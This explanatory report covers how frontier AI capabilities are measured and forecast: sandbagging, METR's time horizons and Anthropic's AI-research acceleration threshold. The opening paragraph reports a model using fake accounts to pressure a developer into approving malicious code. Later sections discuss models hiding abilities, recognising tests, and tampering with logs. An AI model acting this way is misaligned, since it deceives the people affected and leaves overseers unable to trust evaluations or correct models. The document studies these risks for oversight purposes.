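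According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI test to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic agree that it was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer ones behaved better, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. This dispute is about conduct, and a model can behave well in a test of conduct while trying its hardest in a test of ability. But a model that recognises either kind of test could make itself look safer than it is.

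### Do current models hide abilities?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably aren't hiding much, first because they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". This matters because sandbagging works only if it is covert. The model must decide to underperform, choose believable mistakes and keep this up over many tests without leaving signs in its reasoning.

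A model would also need a motive. Anthropic argues that unknown misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) that is both severe and present across situations is very unlikely. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the models in question, and its assessments of their behaviour. In its view, each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence, but only to the extent that they are independent. If models recognised the behavioural assessments as tests, this would weaken both the latest results and the reassuring record of earlier models, which rests partly on similar assessments.

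METR has found some evidence that models are not sandbagging successfully. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also caught many cases of cheating, so it could evidently detect some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident in the measured capabilities.

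Writing for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) adds that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. This is encouraging, but the known incidents are a biased sample, because an incident that left no evidence would not have been found. Rein also warns that such records are useful only as long as the model cannot tamper with them.

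Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument, any of which could undermine the evidence from tests. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as it builds larger models. Evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks. Some forms of misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find, or more harmful, than it expects. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".

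In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the evaluations could have missed misaligned reasoning. In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was about evaluation awareness, which might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour (METR, 2026).

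METR responded to the August report in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning but not independent evidence about the models, because nobody can discover a hidden ability by reading the developer's account.

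There is a fairly good case that current models are not hiding large abilities, because models often unintentionally reveal what they are doing and reviewers have caught plenty of other misconduct. But this does not justify treating the chance of sandbagging as zero.

### What a small chance of sandbagging does to a failed test

Heron's forecasters began with a 70% probability that the model could break into well-defended networks. A failed test lowered that to about 11% if the test detected the ability 95% of the time and wrongly passed a model without it 5% of the time. That calculation assumed that the model was trying. Let s be the probability that a model with the ability would sandbag successfully. Then

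chance that a model with the ability fails = s + (1 − s) × 0.05.

A model without the ability has nothing to hide and fails 95% of the time. If s is 5%, a model with the ability fails 9.75% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives

probability of the ability after a fail = (0.7 × 0.0975) / (0.7 × 0.0975 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

The last column below shows the result for an even better test, which a model with the ability always passes if it tries.

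| Chance of sandbagging (s) | Probability of the ability after a fail | With the better test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 1% | 13% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% | 11% |
| 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 20% | 37% | 33% |

If the chance of sandbagging is 10%, switching to the better test lowers the probability only from 26% to 20%. Keeping the original test but reducing the chance of sandbagging to 1% lowers the probability to 13%. Fine-tuning the model before the test might achieve that reduction if it exposed nine out of ten sandbagging models, but nobody has measured how often it exposes models that sandbag for their own reasons.

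A pass is still strong evidence. With s at 5%, a pass raises the probability that Heron has the ability from 70% to about 98%, almost the same as if sandbagging were impossible.

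## What happens when models outgrow the test?

Heron's score was informative because it broke into some of the 40 networks and failed on others. If a successor broke into all 40, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 91% to 100%, and a far stronger model would get the same result. A test is saturated when the best models nearly always pass it. The developer would know that the successor had passed the old cutoff of 24, but couldn't tell from these networks whether it had reached a higher threshold, such as one for networks that only a few experts can break into.

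METR's time horizons, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, can also hit this ceiling. A task can always be longer, but METR has to calculate each horizon from a fixed set of tasks, and by early 2026 the best models could solve most of the longest ones at least some of the time.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. The suite described in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) had 228 tasks, each with a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

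The model then attempts every task, usually six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how steeply its chances fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, which gives

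50% time horizon = 2^(α/β).

If β is 0.6, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on about 65% of four-hour tasks and 35% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours, which is calculated from the eight-hour horizon and β rather than measured separately, because those two numbers determine the whole curve. METR (2026) points out that a model can therefore improve on the hardest tasks yet get a lower 80% horizon, because its fitted curve becomes flatter.

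The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it either always succeeded or always failed on roughly two thirds of the tasks near that length.

### When too few tasks are hard enough

The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR can locate it well only if the suite has plenty of tasks around and beyond that length. As a simplified example of a suite with too few, suppose a model is known to succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are ten that take people 16 hours. The table shows the horizon from a logistic curve drawn through the success rates at those two lengths.

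| Successes on the ten 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 hours |
| 3 | 7.4 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 30 hours |
| 7 | 91 hours |
| 8 | about 1,800 hours |

A third success raises the horizon by about a third, but a seventh triples it. By then the horizon is far longer than any task in the suite, and the estimate comes from extending a nearly flat curve. A model with a true success rate of 50% on the long tasks would get between three and seven right 89% of the time, so chance alone could put its estimated horizon anywhere from 7 to 91 hours. METR's real estimates are steadier because they use tasks of many lengths, but they also become unstable when the curve has to be extended far beyond the longest tasks.

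Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). With that suite, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which considerably narrowed the intervals for recent models.

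The improvement did not last long. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. She counts 19 software tasks in the data that are estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

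The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it. The interval is lopsided because a few more successes raise a horizon much further than a few more failures lower it.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite was still useful for lower thresholds. If a threshold had been set at a four-hour horizon, the result for Opus 4.6 would have been good evidence of a crossing, because even the lower end of its interval is above four hours. But nobody could have told whether a 24-hour threshold had been crossed.

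### Errors in the human times and the curve

METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, though some come from a handful of attempts and others are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

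Errors that affect all the tasks in the same direction don't cancel out. People differ widely in how long they take to do the same task, and if METR's timings were all off by the typical size of those differences, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. If the estimate were 12 hours, the true horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28, before allowing for chance. METR suspects that its times are too long for an expert who already knows the project, because the people it hires start with little context. But it averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

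Cotra notes that human completion times for long tasks are more often estimates. The best models' horizons therefore depend most on the part of the suite with the fewest tasks and the least reliable human times.

METR (2026) found in March that replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Mistakes on the easiest tasks strongly affect a logistic curve and tend to make it too shallow. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, because it had done very well on some of them. Those high scores appear to be legitimate, so the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate and is not a reason to prefer the lower figure.

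The 80% horizon is more uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates it about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower a model's reliability more than the easy ones raise it. Estimates therefore range from about a tenth of METR's figure, by Moss's argument, up to twice that figure under METR's alternative curves. With this method, it would be very hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold stated at 80% reliability.

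Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models with a curve that could bend, and it predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

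For the strongest models, the flexible curve and the straight line nearly coincide, so the bend does not change the current estimates much. It matters more for forecasts, because there may be other flat or steep stretches beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours. On a flat stretch, a small improvement would move a model past several thresholds at once, while on a steep one the horizon would seem to stall even as the model kept improving.

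### Why the trend is better known than the level

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time, unlike the horizons, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The mathematics of exponential growth explains why. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then

horizon after d months = H₀ × 2^(d/D).

If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor c, every horizon should be c times as long. H₀ changes but D does not. The date at which models reach a given line does change, by

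shift in the crossing date = D × log₂(c).

With a doubling time of four months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves the date by about five months, and a tenfold error moves it by about 13. Moss finds that the tenfold correction to the 80% horizon changes forecasts by at most about a year. An error that makes a single horizon nearly useless can be tolerable in a forecast about the next decade, but not in one about the end of June.

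Having many models also makes it easier to estimate the growth rate. Suppose 26 models are released at even intervals over six years, and each model's horizon estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the growth rate is only about 6%. We could then know quite well how fast the leading models are improving without knowing whether any one of them had crossed the threshold.

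This works only for errors that are independent of a task's length or the same at every length. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possible exception that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the human times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

The trend also depends on what one measures and over which years. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Both models and people succeed less often as tasks get longer, and when their success curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way.

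The January revision left the long-run doubling time, as METR defines it, unchanged at 196 days, but growth in recent years looks faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts it at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours to 40 would take about 11 months at the long-run rate and about 6 at the recent one. These figures don't show which rate will continue, and the data fit more than one path, as Moss's title suggests.

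### A forecast in the old units

METR replaced parts of its test while people were forecasting its results. The January revision changed existing models' time horizons, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and on 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Anyone who scored a forecast in those 11 days would have used a number that METR then withdrew.

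METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went further by adding more open-ended tasks and some with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Calibrating new tasks of that length takes a lot of skilled work, since four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours if everyone finishes.

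For example, a forecast from January 2026 gave a 60% chance of a model with a horizon of at least 24 hours by the end of the year. Although the new suite also gives its results in hours, they may not show whether the forecast was right. Two suites can give the same model different horizons, because the tasks in one may be harder for AI models than tasks of equal length in the other.

The usual remedy is to run some models on both suites and work out a conversion. If their horizons were a quarter shorter on the new suite, 24 hours on the old suite would correspond to 18 on the new one. A model that scored 20 hours on the new suite would then have passed the converted threshold but not the 24-hour threshold as written, and the forecaster and a critic could each claim to be right.

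The conversion also has to come from models that both suites can measure, and the old suite was unreliable above 16 hours. Applying the conversion at 24 hours assumes that the relationship still holds beyond that range. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. If so, even a conversion that fits every shared model may not hold for stronger ones. I would trust a conversion for about a doubling beyond the shared range and not much further, which covers this example but not a forecast of 200 hours.

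Hours may also stop being a sensible unit. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. Cotra, whose January forecast of time horizons soon looked too low, suspects that much long software work can be divided in the same way. A team can split a month-long project into parts, even though it can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. An AI that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by handing out the parts, and its time horizon could jump without much change in its underlying ability. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the time a large team would need instead. That might measure difficulty better, but earlier forecasts made in the old hours would no longer be directly comparable with new results.

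A forecaster can prevent some of these disputes by naming the version of the suite and saying what should happen if METR replaces it. METR could help by keeping enough of the old tasks in each new suite to report figures for both the old and new versions.

### Work without an answer key

METR's suite is weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, which are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train models by reinforcement learning. METR's November update therefore included work that needs judgement and bears on automating AI research. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

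These results fit evidence from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work with estimates on METR's scale for the same models. The METR-scale estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

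The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam's METR-scale figures are conversions from Epoch AI's general capability index, not METR measurements, and they use the 80% level, where METR's method is weakest. Some requests in real work may also be impossible as stated, and if a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length. I still find it hard to attribute a factor of 33 to these problems alone. A forecast that a model will do a week of a researcher's work should not be scored by whether the model reaches a week-long horizon on automatically graded tasks.

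The evaluation-design test has the opposite problem to saturation. When no model produces anything useful, the test cannot distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is far from it, just as 40 break-ins out of 40 could not distinguish Heron's successor from a stronger model. Forecasters also have no trend to extend until some model scores above zero.

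## Did Anthropic's models cross the AI research acceleration threshold in 2026?

No single test, saturated or not, could show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold for AI research, because the threshold depends on how fast the company's models are improving and on whether AI is the cause. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying both questions and concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, so the best available estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

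### From "dramatic acceleration" to a doubling

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training computation with better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computation.

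Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, described AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that the language could be clearer, and on 2 April Anthropic issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with a new definition. The company wrote in its change log that the edit did not significantly change the substance.

The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in it as two conditions:

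1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research and development (R&D).
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating that work, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition is about a ratio:

acceleration = current rate of progress / fastest sustained rate before AI helped much.

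Two companies using the same model could get different ratios, because one might have more computing power for experiments or might have been improving faster to begin with. A forecast of this crossing therefore has to account for the company as well as the model.

### The February report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from one of these models automating R&D, in any domain, was very low. It based this partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model.

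METR reviewed the argument in May and did not think the evidence supported the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose ten people are asked whether a model could do a colleague's job, and nine say no while the tenth leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a no gives 0 yeses out of 10, and the 95% Wilson interval for the share of staff who would say yes has an upper limit of 28%. If the tenth person would have said yes, the upper limit is 40%.

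METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. This criticism turned out to matter more, because by the autumn the debate centered on that possibility. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make and still found the case inadequate.

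METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence, but more evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated R&D in any of them. The evaluations are the better evidence, since a company that had automated such work might well keep quiet about it. Someone who bet against Anthropic in February because its evidence was poor would have lost the bet despite having good reasons for it.

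### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low but was less sure of this because its best task-based tests had saturated. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic did not think progress had doubled but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

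METR had access to a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

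METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and argued that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The criticism is fair, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below two and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. It did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

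The results appeared on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report METR's central estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

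METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

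Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. The redacted evidence therefore may not settle whether the threshold was crossed.

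Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion about that division. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

The same day, METR separately published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the August risk report that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

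### Four answers to one question

Anthropic's published figures were lower than METR's. The company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Adding recent internal models to the data raised the estimate to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

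According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its early November share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention what might happen, so the phrase commits Anthropic to little. But it differs greatly from the August wording.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quoted this conclusion and found METR's results unsurprising. He thought the pace had obviously doubled.

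| Who | Published | Period judged | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | August | to mid-July | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | September | to September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, share-offering filing | early November | near future | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR, review of the August report | 5 November | mid-July | Plausibly crossed |
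| METR, acceleration assessment | 5 November | October | About twice the earlier rate |
| Cotra | 6 November | October | Already crossed |

Some of these positions are compatible because they concern different dates. If the pace was still rising, Anthropic could have been below the threshold in July and above it in October. Only Anthropic's August judgement and METR's review of it conflict over the same models, and that conflict is mild because "plausibly crossed" allows that the models had not crossed it.

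Anthropic and METR also have similar estimates of the ratio. Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not yet been crossed, while Cotra treated a ratio of about 2 as enough.

### The chance that the ratio exceeds 2

METR's interval can be turned into a rough probability. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because doubling and halving then become steps of the same size. The upper end of the interval is 2.8, so the standard error on that side is

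σ = ln(2.8/1.9)/1.96 ≈ 0.20.

The threshold is 2 and the estimate is 1.9. On a log scale, the gap is ln(2/1.9) ≈ 0.05, or about a quarter of a standard error. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance that the true value is above the threshold is about 40%.

The calculation treats a confidence interval as if it gave the probability of each value, which is reasonable only for someone with no strong view beforehand. Someone who had expected a ratio near 1.2 should put the probability below 40%. The calculation also uses only the upper half of a lopsided interval. Averaging the two halves gives 37%, and centring the curve on the middle of the interval instead of on 1.9 gives 56%.

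The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale. The table shows how changing some of these affects the 40%. The second row treats METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9 as a 95% interval for the error from the method, which is only a guess at how likely the extremes are.

| Assumption | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2 |
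|---|---|
| Estimate of 1.9, score uncertainty only | 40% |
| Estimate of 1.9, also allowing for the choice of analysis | 44% |
| Estimate of 1.4 (all developers), score uncertainty only | 4% |
| Estimate of 1.4, also allowing for the choice of analysis | 13% |

Adding uncertainty barely changes the 40% estimate, because a wider distribution centred near the threshold has about half its weight on each side. Moving the centre changes the estimate far more. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is centred on 2. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, which are about equally far from 2 in proportion. Taken at face value, this implies a roughly 50% chance that the rate had doubled by October.

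The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from a problem with the units. To build an index like AECI, researchers estimate how difficult each task is and how far apart the tasks lie on the scale. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in the first year, 115 in the second and 144 in the third. The yearly gain rose from 15 points to 29, a ratio of 1.9. If the tasks at the top of the scale were a fifth closer together than the index assumes, the last gain would be worth about 23 points and the ratio would be 1.5. The scores and their ranking would still be just as accurate. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so more benchmark results of the same kind may not narrow the range much.

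### Twice which earlier rate?

The estimate of the earlier rate of progress could by itself decide whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by the ratio of 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15.3. If the earlier rate were 14.5, the ratio would be exactly 2, so an error of less than one point a year is enough to put Anthropic on the other side of the threshold.

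METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with the overall pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in its baseline period. If Anthropic had earlier sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio would be only 1.6. METR's ratio could also be too low, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI coding tools for part of the baseline period. If the rate without those tools would have been 13 points a year, the ratio would be 2.2.

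The figure of 1.4 for all developers raises a similar doubt. METR offers two explanations for why it is so much lower than the 1.9 for Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier figures may be understated, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure may not reflect Anthropic's research. METR does not choose between them. Which explanation is right is the most important open question about the measurement, because the chance of a crossing is about ten times as high with 1.9 as with 1.4.

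A one-off jump could also look like a faster rate. On dprkay's reading, the Mythos models brought a large jump, after which progress continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24.5, and a single jump of 4.5 points would bring the year's gain to 29 even though the underlying pace never doubled. METR considered whether there had been only a jump, and the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely. But a jump plus a smaller lasting change also fits the data well, and only results from future models can distinguish the two explanations.

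### How much of it was AI?

The second condition is that AI caused the speed-up. METR's guess of 80% is subjective, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much to AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying far more ideas because each one no longer took a day or two to implement.

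Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are often much higher than 2, but they measure something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, and warned that this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from the same figure that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR, which had criticized the February survey, treated this as very loose evidence.

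Cotra explains why a large gain for researchers produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. Training computation contributes part of the progress and does not grow faster just because researchers do. Better algorithms contribute the rest, and finding them takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up researchers by a factor of L speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by only √L. When a share s of ordinary progress comes from algorithms,

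overall acceleration = (1 − s) + s × √L.

If s is between a half and two thirds, which roughly matches Cotra's figures, doubling the overall pace requires a researcher speed-up, L, of between about 6 and 9. Cotra raises this to around 10 because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. A researcher speed-up of 2, the minimum in Kwa's calculation, would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.3. The staff's figure of 12 would give a factor of between 2.2 and 2.6, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

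Cotra finds it striking that the polls were so close to the speed-up she calculated. The agreement is weak evidence that the threshold was crossed. People are poor at estimating how much faster AI makes them, and because of the formula's square root and other inputs, quite different answers would also have seemed consistent with METR's estimate. For example, if the staff had said 6, the formula would have given an acceleration of about 1.7 to 2.

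### What the policy's words require

How much the 80% matters depends on how one reads the second condition. On a loose reading, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible main cause. METR's guess is enough for the latter. On a strict reading, AI's contribution alone has to double the pace. At an acceleration of 1.9, the extra progress is 0.9 times the earlier rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. On this reading, overall progress would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate for Anthropic to cross the threshold. The calculation that gave a 40% chance of exceeding 2 gives about 20% for exceeding 2.25.

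Cotra's summary supports the loose reading, since it requires only that the doubling be "plausibly attributable" to AI, and Cotra's verdict is easiest to defend on that reading. However, "plausibly" lowers the standard of proof only for the cause. Someone can accept that AI is probably responsible for any speedup and still doubt that the pace has doubled.

The first condition includes progress that Anthropic "expects" as well as progress it observes. If "expects" covers the near future, a forecast of a doubling is enough to meet the condition, and a company that believes it will "imminently" reach the threshold may already have reached it. If "expects" refers only to the company's best judgement of the current pace, Anthropic could say "imminently" without contradicting itself. Either way, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on its own expectations, and most of the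 evidence behind them is confidential.

The threshold also concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, and METR is uncertain how far gains on them carry over to other work. Even if the ratio on AECI were well above 2, critics could therefore argue that overall progress had not doubled. Anthropic could equally argue that its staff's judgement about the rest of the work should count. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

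On 5 November, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A forecast judged by news reports might have been settled that day, although METR's benchmark estimate was below 2.

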